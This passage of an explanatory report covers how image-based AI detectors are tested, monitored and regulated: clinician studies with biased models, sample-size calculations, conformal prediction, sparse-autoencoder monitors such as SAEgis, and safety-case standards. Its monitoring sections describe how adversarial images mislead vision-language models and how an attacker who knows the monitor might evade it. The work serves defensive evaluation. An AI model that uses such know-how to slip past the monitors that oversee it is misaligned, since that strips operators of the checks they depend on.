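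Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

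| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points with the biased model, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, although much of the harm would remain even with a 7.2-point gain. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model is weak evidence that heat maps helped, because it is a small difference between two uncertain estimates.

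Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this clue, a clinician would have to notice the highlighted bone, realise that the model was using it as a sign of age, and discount the prediction. A written label such as "low bone density" might make the first step easier, but Jabbour and colleagues tested only heat maps.

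The AI's net effect also depends on how often its predictions are biased. Based on the study's estimates, advice without heat maps would lower average accuracy if more than about a fifth of predictions were biased. With heat maps, that threshold would be about a third. A hospital would have to measure its own model's rate, because the researchers set the rate at half for the experiment.

### Looking for a cue nobody has mentioned

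Developers have more time than clinicians to inspect a model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images of a single class. They counted a model as relying on one of these cues if adding it to other images switched the model's prediction to that class for more than 85% of them.

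Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when it was present and the model relied on it. But they also highlighted it for models that didn't rely on it, so a highlighted tag was not proof of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. When the images contained no cue, the explanations gave little warning that the model was flawed.

Sparse latents could have the same limitation. A latent for a hospital tag should be inactive on an X-ray without one, so it won't appear in the explanation of that image. Auditors need to search a large and varied set of images, including the model's mistakes. In the Allen School's account, Janizek, one of DeGrave's co-authors, says that a COVID-19 model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that its problems become clear only after looking at many.

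Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some of them knew about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The concept test measures how sensitive the model is to a concept the user names, and the last method shows the training images that most influenced a prediction.

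| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw the concept test rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning. That is fair if success means rejecting the model, but heat maps and concept tests lowered those people's ratings of the shortcut model from 4 to 3 without lowering their ratings of the sound one. Showing influential training images lowered their ratings of both models, which looks more like general caution.

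*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation. A difference that a score can measure may be too subtle for a person to notice, so experiments like the one with the dog classifier are still needed.

### Better decisions or greater confidence

Explanations can raise or lower a doctor's trust in a model without improving the doctor's decisions. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two diagnoses for each of 100 scans, and the model is right on 80 of them. If the doctor always follows the model, the doctor is also right on 80. If explanations then lead the doctor to overrule 10 of the model's 20 wrong answers but also 10 of its 80 right ones, the doctor is still right on 80.

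Studies should therefore record separately how often people accept correct answers and how often they overrule wrong ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, for example, measures both diagnostic accuracy and whether physicians submit diagnoses that match the AI's incorrect suggestions. The same design would suit a study of sparse features, with some clinicians seeing only the model's answer and others also seeing the named features.

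### Explanations or evidence of outcomes?

DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because a model can pass a test at a new hospital by using a shortcut that also works there. One problem with such a shortcut is that the doctor may already know the fact it relies on. Suppose a patient's age doubles the odds of COVID-19, and the doctor has taken this into account and put the probability at one in three, or odds of 1 to 2. If the model doubles the odds again because it has inferred the patient's age from the X-ray, the doctor arrives at one in two by counting age twice, even though the X-ray has added no evidence of disease.

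Critics of explanations, including Afroogh and colleagues, would rely on tested results instead. A randomised trial, such as the Swedish one on mammography screening, compares outcomes with and without AI, so it can detect harm from a shortcut that nobody has identified. Jabbour and colleagues' results support the critics, since heat maps didn't reliably protect clinicians from a biased model. They also cast doubt on US Food and Drug Administration guidance that, as Malcom and Smith describe it, says clinicians should be able to review a model's reasoning.

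Trials cover only particular hospitals, patients and equipment. If a hospital later buys a new scanner, knowing which cues the model uses can help it decide whether the trial's results still apply. A model that relies on shoulder position, for example, would need retesting if radiographers started positioning patients differently.

The evidence is therefore stronger for requiring developers to investigate a model's cues than for requiring clinicians to read an explanation of each case. DeGrave and colleagues could examine many images and swap the markers to test their suspicion, which a doctor with one patient can't do. Even for developers, it is sometimes easier to start with the data than with an explanation of the model. When the researchers averaged the X-rays from each source, the differences in side markers and image borders were visible without any analysis of a network.

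## Testing the whole detection system

Even a complete and correct explanation of which cues a detector uses would not show how often it is wrong, so testers have to count its misses and false alarms on cases with known answers. They have to test the whole system, including the camera, the threshold, any monitoring software and the person who acts on an alarm, because a fault in any of these can lead to a bad decision even when the detector's score is good.

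### How many cases a low miss rate takes

If a detector misses a fraction p of real hazards, the chance that it catches n independent hazards without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995. So if a detector catches about 3,000 independent hazards without a miss, its developers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after n hazards without a miss is about 3/n.

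Any miss raises the number of cases needed for the same claim:

| Misses in the test | Real cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

The team has to choose its row before the test begins. If it plans for 3,000 cases, sees one miss and then extends the test to 4,740, a detector that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. A detector also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. One that misses 1 in 3,000 has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a miss.

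The calculation assumes independent cases, but video frames are not independent: a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. With m frames per clip and a correlation ρ between misses in the same clip, n frames provide about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 3,000 frames from 100 clips, with a correlation of 0.5, are equivalent to about 194 independent frames. Counting clips or patients is therefore safer than counting images.

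The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 pedestrians appear at night, flagging all 30 shows only that the miss rate at night is below about 10%. Testing a separate claim for each of three lighting conditions at four sites requires 12 × 3,000 = 36,000 real cases. To be 95% confident in all twelve claims at once, the team would need about 5,500 cases for each, or 66,000 in total.

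Even very large studies can have too few cases in small groups to give a clear answer. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women, of whom 2,001 had cancer. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the 95% interval for the system's sensitivity ran from 16 percentage points below the first human reader's to equal to it, which is compatible with a serious disparity or none. A team that can't collect more cases should make a weaker claim, such as a miss rate below 1% after 300 cases without a miss.

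### When hazards are rare

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common hazards are, even though sensitivity and specificity don't. Zhou measured a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 11.4% for Qwen2.5-VL on unedited photographs. Given 10,000 images from building sites, 100 of which show a worker in danger, a detector with those rates would flag about 93 of the hazards and 8,771 of the 9,900 safe scenes. An alarm would therefore raise the chance that a worker is in danger from 1% to only 1.05%, and the absence of one would lower it to 0.6%.

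The next table keeps the sensitivity at 92.9% and changes only the specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms per real one | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 94 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 11 | 8.6% |
| 99% | 1.1 | 48% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

With hazards this rare, a model with 90% specificity still raises eleven false alarms for every real one. This problem often doesn't show up in test sets because half their images contain a hazard. On Zhou's balanced set of 140 photographs, 51% of the same model's alarms were real.

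### Choosing the test images

The calculation above treats every safe image as equally hard, which is unrealistic. All of Zhou's safe photographs contained both a worker and an excavator. Researchers call such images hard negatives because they contain everything that usually accompanies the hazard but not the hazard itself. A detector that labels every empty site safe, but only 11.4% of hard negatives, would have a specificity of 91% on a test set of 900 empty sites and 100 hard negatives. The team should report specificity separately for hard negatives, then calculate the expected number of false alarms from how often such scenes occur in service.

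Counterfactual pairs, such as images of the same worker near an excavator and far from it, are an even stricter test if a detector gets credit only for classifying both images correctly. A detector that always answers HAZARD has 100% sensitivity but gets no pairs right, and random guessing gets a quarter of them right. Pairs usually involve editing, so they can't replace natural images. Zhou's relation probe did well on edited pairs but no better than chance on ordinary photographs.

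A test's correct answers need to be chosen as carefully as its images. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months, so their list of cancers included those that appeared between screenings or at the next one. Against this list, the system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When they counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the system's sensitivity was 91.3%. Both figures are correct, but the higher one leaves out most of the cancers that people had missed. A test of a fake-face detector would have the same flaw if it included only the fakes that moderators had caught.

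A threshold can become unsuitable at new sites or with new cameras, even when the detector ranks images as well as before. In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran the mammography system at 12 sites in London without letting it influence care. They had set its threshold using older mammograms. After about two weeks, it was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team made the threshold stricter, and the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Its AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and new data, so it still ranked mammograms well.

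There was a warning sign in the old data, where one newer scanner model had a recall rate of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor from the same manufacturer. A test set should therefore include images from scanners that sites are about to buy as well as those they already own.

Two weeks were long enough to notice too many recalls, but too short to learn how the new threshold affected misses. Screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women in the London study, and cancers that screening missed can take years to appear. With rare hazards in general, operators can count alarms at once but often learn of misses late or never, so lowering the alarm rate looks like an improvement at first.

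Deliberate attacks need a separate test because an attacker searches for the images that the detector handles worst. A detector could catch 3,000 ordinary forgeries without a miss and still fail against an attacker every time. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) cites a study in which subtly altered images misled GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, almost every time. In a useful test, skilled people have the same access as a real attacker, and the results include how many attempts they made and how much they had to change the image.

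### A trial with outcomes

Test sets measure a detector's answers, but not whether the people it advises ignore those answers or trust them too much. A randomised trial gives the best evidence of what happens in practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on one such trial, of 105,934 women in Swedish breast screening. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. For the other half, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and helped them find suspicious areas.

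| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row matters most, because these are largely cancers that screening failed to catch in time. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. Misses are hard to measure even with more than 100,000 participants, because the comparison rests on only about 175 cancers in all.

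The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Sensitivity with AI is then 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. If the rate of cancers found between screenings had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have harmed anyone. Reassuringly, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for the earliest, non-invasive ones, where overdiagnosis is a particular concern. But Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

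Screening with AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial is much stronger evidence for using the system in that programme than any explanation of its latents could be.

The Swedish trial is weaker evidence about anything that has changed since. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 of the software, which the trial used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to almost the same share of cancers found between screenings (44.5% and 45.0%). A hospital that installs the new version can't assume that the trial's figures still hold, even if most of the changes are improvements.

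The people who use a detector can change as well. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the decline, but it is a good reason to test what happens when a detector is switched off, since a hospital or a building site will sometimes have to work without one.

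### Confidence and conformal prediction

No test set can cover every condition, so operators also need to monitor a detector in service, as some laws require. The easiest signal to obtain is the detector's own confidence. If an image scores close to the threshold, the system can send it to a person for review.

Neural networks are often confident about images unlike their training data, though, and how badly this affects a monitor depends on the network. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of telling ImageNet photographs from eight sets of unfamiliar images. On a Vision Transformer, two scores based only on the network's output averaged AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.75, while methods that also used its internal activations scored 0.87 to 0.92. On ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, the same two scores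 reached 0.87, close to the best method's 0.90.

Conformal prediction uses a detector's scores to set a guaranteed limit on its error rate. An engineer collects n real hazards that were not used in training, lists the detector's scores for them and sets the threshold at the kth lowest. The chance that the next hazard scores below the threshold is then at most k/(n + 1). With 99 pedestrians and the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the chance of a miss is at most 5%. Andéol and colleagues apply this method to object detectors in two steps. They first choose a confidence threshold that limits missed objects, then enlarge the boxes and lengthen the lists of possible categories until location and category errors are also within set limits.

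The guarantee needs no assumptions about how the network works, which makes it attractive for a model that nobody can interpret. But it assumes that the calibration images and the images in service are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A new camera, a new forgery tool or the first snow of winter breaks this assumption, and the method does not detect the change.

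The guarantee is also an average over conditions. A miss rate of 5% could consist of 1.25% by day and 20% at night, if one pedestrian in five appears at night. It is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 999 pedestrians and the threshold at the lowest score, the expected miss rate is 1 in 1,000, but there is a 37% chance that the actual rate is higher. To be 95% confident that it isn't, the engineer needs 2,995 pedestrians, the same number as in the sample-size calculation, so conformal prediction doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

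A limit on misses also does not restrict false alarms. If one of the 999 pedestrians is almost invisible and scores 0.02, the threshold drops to 0.02 and the detector may flag nearly everything.

### Sparse features as a test for unfamiliar images

A monitor for broken assumptions must detect unusual images, and several researchers have tried sparse autoencoders for this. Karmacharya and colleagues train one at each of several layers and record the average latent values μ for every category. For a new image with latent values z, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between z and the μ of the category that the network predicted, then averages over the layers. A low average marks the image as unfamiliar. For example, if μ is (3, 1, 0) at one layer, an image with latents (2, 1, 0) has a similarity of 0.99 there, and one with (1, 0, 3) has 0.30.

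On the Vision Transformer, this method had an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven competing methods. On ResNet-50, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.896 and 0.893. A simple nearest-neighbour method on ordinary activations improved even more when it used several layers, so some of the gain comes from using several layers rather than from the sparse latents.

Averages like these include easy cases such as handwritten digits. On SSB-Hard, a set of categories that closely resemble those in ImageNet, the monitor's AUROC with the Vision Transformer was only 0.726. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the monitor also accepted 84% of the unfamiliar ones. Fakes from a new generator are probably hard cases too, since a good forgery looks like the faces the detector was trained on.

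Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, offer an account of what goes wrong inside the network. When a Vision Transformer mistook an unfamiliar object for a plant pot, the latents most typical of plant pots were active, but more weakly and more evenly than for real plant pots. Their monitor takes the most typical latents of the predicted category, divides each value by the total, and compares the resulting shares P with the usual shares Q:

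D = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

If the usual shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an image with exactly those shares scores 0, and one with shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 0.17. An image that activates all three latents at half their usual strength also scores 0, because dividing by the total gives it the usual shares. The score therefore loses part of the signal that Oh and colleagues found.

### SAEgis and deliberate attacks

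SAEgis, the monitor that *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* proposes, looks for images that someone has subtly altered to mislead a vision-language model. It works as follows:

1. Train a TopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ordinary images.
2. Run 800 clean and 100 attacked images through the model, and score each latent by its highest activation multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the number of patches where it is active.
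3. Keep the 256 latents whose average score rises most under attack.
4. For a new image, count how many of these latents are active per patch, on average.
5. Flag the image if the count exceeds a threshold that 2% of a separate set of 100 clean images exceed.

The best version averages the counts from three layers. A comparison method works without the autoencoder, checking whether the model's ordinary activations are closer to the average for clean images or the average for attacked ones. The table gives averages over three kinds of attack. Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked images. Precision is the share of flagged images that had been attacked.

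| Method, three layers | Precision, same dataset | Recall, same dataset | Precision, new dataset | Recall, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis | 97.7% | 97.0% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary activations | 97.6% | 98.6% | 71.4% | 99.9% |

Sparse latents gave the monitor no advantage on familiar data but a large one on new data, such as medical images after tuning on everyday photographs. This is one of the better results for sparse latents in any safety task.

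The false-alarm rate is less reassuring. A precision of 93.1% and a recall of 96.2% on a balanced test imply that SAEgis flagged about 7% of clean images from new datasets, against a target of 2%. In its worst case, the three-layer version flagged 22 of 100 clean images. The clean images used to set the threshold came from a different source than the test images, so the exchangeability assumption failed, as it would for a conformal threshold. If 1 in 1,000 images in service were an attack, a 7% false-alarm rate would mean only about 1.3% of alarms were real.

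The same problem may explain much of the comparison method's poor results. With one layer, it sometimes flagged every image in the new dataset, which suggests that its threshold was wrong. Without an AUROC, it is unclear whether the method still ranked attacked images above clean ones. Resetting both thresholds on clean images from the new site would make the comparison fairer and take little extra work, since it requires no attacked images.

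When the researchers tuned the monitors on one kind of attack and tested them on another, the number of layers mattered more than sparsity. On one dataset, the single-layer version of SAEgis caught 35% of attacks and the comparison method caught 4%, but with three layers both caught nearly all.

The attackers in these experiments were trying to fool the vision-language model, not the monitor. Someone who knew about SAEgis could look for an alteration that misleads the model without activating the 256 latents. In Li, Srinivas and colleagues' work on text, tiny edits changed which latents were active without notably changing the model's activations, which suggests that such an attack may be feasible. Until someone tests it, the 96.2% recall applies only to attackers who don't know about the monitor.

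### Linear probes and neurons as monitors

A linear probe is the obvious alternative to a sparse monitor. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two on a language model in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new collections of requests and new ways of disguising them. They had expected a probe that used only a few latents to transfer better, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

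Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A single autoencoder latent couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 latents could fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also lost accuracy when it was applied to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so the reconstruction was missing some of the relevant information.

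Results for images are more mixed. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using either a model's ordinary embeddings or its sparse latents. With DINOv2, using the latents raised accuracy from 58.2% to 61.8% on photographs chosen to be difficult, but lowered it from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and other artistic images. With ResNet, the latents lowered accuracy on all four unfamiliar collections.

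SAEgis does not clearly contradict the DeepMind result, because its comparison method used averages instead of a trained probe and applied its threshold to new data without adjustment. The targets were also very different, since DeepMind looked for harmful intent, which people can label in thousands of examples, and SAEgis looked for attacks, which may leave faint traces across many latents. For a known target with plenty of labels, a linear probe is the better starting point, though it can also fail on new images, as Zhou's did.

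Smith and colleagues found latents more useful for inspecting the data. They quickly used them to find that harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and removed these differences before training the final probes. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues similarly recommended sparse autoencoders for discovery and a labelled dataset when the target is definite.

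A sparse monitor should also beat a network of the same size that has no interpretable features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes such a control. Researchers used latents from a driving model to correct the model's choice of path, which reduced the average error in the car's position over five seconds by 3.44%. An encoder of the same design, trained from random weights on this task alone, reduced it by 2.86%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding a trainable component, regardless of what its features meant.

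Neurons have a practical advantage over latents because they don't change unless the model does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes two autoencoders trained on the same layer of a language model from different random starts. Only about 4% of latents closely matched a neuron in the model, but 83% of these reappeared in the other autoencoder, compared with 1.2% of the rest. If vision models behave similarly, an operator who retrains the autoencoder behind a monitor will lose most of its latents and have to choose and test a new set. A monitor that uses neurons avoids this problem. However, Shone and Dunlap's neuron-based detectors of harmful text usually did worse than trained classifiers. Nobody has yet compared neurons, latents and probes as monitors of the same vision detector.

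### A monitor makes mistakes too

A monitor is a second detector, so its own sensitivity and specificity need to be measured, and it needs testing at new sites. Research on detecting unfamiliar images usually sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar ones. At that threshold, a monitor checking ten images a second from a vehicle camera would give a false warning every two seconds on average. Requiring several warnings in a row would help only if false warnings rarely persist from one image to the next. The monitor's designers also have to decide what a warning does. Braking that is safe on an empty road is dangerous in fast traffic, and a radiologist can recheck a few scans a day but not a few hundred.

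The benefit of a monitor depends on whether it fails on the same images as the detector. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the monitor overlooks 10% of difficult scenes. If the failures are unrelated, both fail for 1 pedestrian in 1,000. But if fog weakens the activations that both rely on, the monitor might overlook half of the detector's misses, and both would fail for 1 pedestrian in 200.

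All the monitors described above read the activations of the model they monitor. They can therefore use information that doesn't affect the model's answer, such as the distance between a worker and an excavator. But they can't detect anything the model didn't encode, such as a distant worker who covers only part of one patch. Changes to the model can also disable them. SAEgis uses Qwen2.5-VL rather than the newer Qwen3-VL because the newer model feeds visual information into several layers of its language model, which makes the signals harder to follow. A separate sensor such as radar, or a second model with different training data, is likely to fail in different situations from the original model, though it costs more.

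Engineers need to measure how often the monitor fails when the detector has already failed, because multiplying their separate failure rates assumes that the failures are independent. A good detector rarely fails, so a test produces few cases for measuring this. A test with 3,000 pedestrians and a 1% miss rate yields about 30 misses. Even if the monitor catches all 30, the engineers can be 95% confident only that it overlooks fewer than about 10% of the detector's misses. To claim with the same confidence that the combined system misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000, they have to run the detector and the monitor together on about 3,000 independent cases and find none that gets past both.

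## Safety cases, standards and law

Before a detector goes into service, someone has to decide whether the test results, the monitoring plan and any explanations together justify using it. In many industries, the developer sets out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards and laws influence what the argument has to cover, and they generally address performance more than whether an explanation is faithful.

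### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones, support each with evidence, and give an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the large one. They also record doubts, often called defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it.

Suppose an excavator has an alarm that warns the operator when a worker comes too close. Workers enter the danger zone unseen 200 times a year, and without the alarm one in 50 of these entries would cause an injury, or four injuries a year. If the site owner will accept at most one injury in 25 years, the alarm and the operator together can fail on no more than one entry in 100. Timed trials suggest that operators react too late to one alarm in 200, so the detector can miss at most about one entry in 200.

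| Claim | Evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important hazards | Site observation, accident reports | Nobody considered workers crouching behind the bucket |
| The detector misses at most 1 entry in 200 | About 600 independent entries without a miss | Every worker in the test was standing |
| Operators react in time to 199 alarms in 200 | Timed trials | The operators knew that someone was watching them |
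| False alarms are rare enough for operators to keep responding | Alarm counts from several months of use | The trial site was unusually quiet |
| Conditions in service match those in the test | Monitoring, and a rule for switching the alarm off | The site installs a new camera |

More data of the same kind won't necessarily remove a doubt. Testing the model on another 1,000 standing workers, for example, would show nothing about how it handles crouching ones. The team would have to test it on crouching workers, exclude work where people crouch near the machine, or add a sensor that doesn't depend on posture.

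The claims also depend on each other. If the detector raises eleven false alarms for every real one, operators may start ignoring it, and then the trial's figure for late reactions no longer applies.

None of the evidence in the table explains how the detector works. A developer can make a safety case without any such explanation, so anyone who adds one should specify which claim it supports or which doubt it answers.

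### Four uses for a feature explanation

If an auditor finds a latent in the excavator detector that seems to respond to high-visibility vests, how much evidence they need about it depends on its role in the safety case.

| Use | Claims that need evidence | Result if the explanation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | None in advance | A wasted test |
| Choosing extra test cases | Meaning | Tests that vary the wrong property |
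| Investigating a failure | Meaning and use, on the images involved | A repair that doesn't work |
| Supporting a claim about unseen conditions | Stability, meaning, use and transfer | Reliance on a detector that may fail |

Even an unreliable latent can help find hazards. For example, if it suggests that the detector might miss workers without vests, the team can photograph such workers and count how many the detector misses. That count is valid even if the latent's label is wrong.

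If the team uses a latent's label to choose extra test cases, the label has to be right. If the latent responds to reflective strips, a test with plain orange vests and plain grey jackets won't show whether the strips matter. The team should still keep its ordinary test cases, because leaving some out on the basis of the explanation would mean making a claim about untested conditions.

After an accident, investigators want to know why the detector missed a particular worker. They need evidence that the latent's label is right and that the detector relied on the latent in the frames where it missed the worker. One way to test that reliance is to patch in the latent's value from a similar frame where the detector found the worker. Investigators also need evidence of stability if a second team has to repeat the analysis. The explanation doesn't have to apply to other sites, but any repair based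 on it needs a new test.

A claim about unseen conditions could save the most work. If workers wear vests in five colours, testing each colour separately to the same standard would take about 3,000 entries. If the developer could show that colour makes no difference, about 600 entries with mixed colours might be enough. A latent for body shape that drives the detector's score would support that claim but not prove it, because another part of the network might still respond to colour.

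An easier test is to recolour the vests in existing photographs and compare the scores. An explanation would be more valuable for conditions that nobody can photograph or simulate yet, such as fakes from a future generator, but nobody can check whether the explanation transfers to those conditions. At best, the developer can show that it has held across many different past generators.

### Vehicles and aircraft

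ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a pedestrian detector works as designed but misses people in fog. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Feature explanations could help with that search by suggesting new tests. The developer sets the acceptance criteria, and the standard has no universal limit on missed pedestrians.

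ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a type of document ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard. It calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the data, the model, its testing and its behaviour in service. Explainability is one of several properties that can contribute to the argument.

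UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, applies to products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no minimum score for performance. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For the excavator alarm, one indicator could be the share of entries that a second sensor detects and the camera misses.

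AMLAS, a method published by University of York researchers in 2021, gives detailed instructions for the machine-learning part of a safety case. It has six stages, from defining the model's role in the system to deploying the model, and provides a template argument for each. The safety requirements always include performance and robustness, but they include interpretability only if the developer can link it to a safety outcome. The same condition is sensible for feature explanations.

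The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, goes furthest on explanations. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates explanations for engineers and accident investigators from those for pilots and other users. EASA asks applicants to work out who needs an explanation and when, and to ensure the explanations users receive are valid. The concept paper is guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications based on this work.

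### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a draft of its nonbinding recommendations for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Finishing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

For performance testing, the draft advises that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Developers should set success criteria before the study, account for statistical uncertainty when judging the result, and report results for subgroups, including by sex, age, ethnicity, site and camera brand. For devices that help doctors read images, the main evidence is usually a study of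 how well doctors perform with and without the device.

The draft also warns about software that rejects poor-quality images before they reach the model, because those images may be the hardest cases. If such a filter rejects 100 of 1,000 scans with tumours and the detector flags 855 of the remaining 900, the detector's sensitivity is 95% on the scans it receives, but the whole device flags only 85.5% of the scans with tumours.

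The draft recommends a monitoring plan to detect changes in performance, patients, input data and users' behaviour. Under the 510(k) route, a developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA generally doesn't ask the developer to submit a plan unless the rules for that type of device require one. Under the stricter premarket approval route, the FDA can make a plan a condition of approval.

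An appendix on transparency says that explanation tools can be valuable but warns that badly designed ones could "significantly mislead users". It recommends that developers validate these tools through appropriate testing and leaves the choice of test to them. A study in which doctors understood the heat maps and made better decisions might count, but it wouldn't show that the maps were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, with its random highlights, could pass such a study.

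The appendix also states that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. This is a reason for caution, because an unfaithful explanation could have the same effect.

Vision-language models that write medical reports raise further questions about risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The FDA (2026) asked for comments on these topics in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on the subject in the same fiscal year.

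### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act is binding, but most of its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. The two main dates are now 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain kinds of police work, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

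Annex I has two sections, and the Act's duties apply directly only to products in Section A, so the detectors discussed so far fall under quite different rules.

| Detector | Legal route | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-image detector that police use to assess evidence | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Tumour detector in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Annex I, Section A | 2 August 2028 |
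| Alarm that is a safety component of an excavator | Machinery law (Section B) | New machinery requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Pedestrian detector in a car | Vehicle law (Section B) | Depends on future vehicle rules |
| Fake-face detector for content moderators | Probably not high-risk | None |

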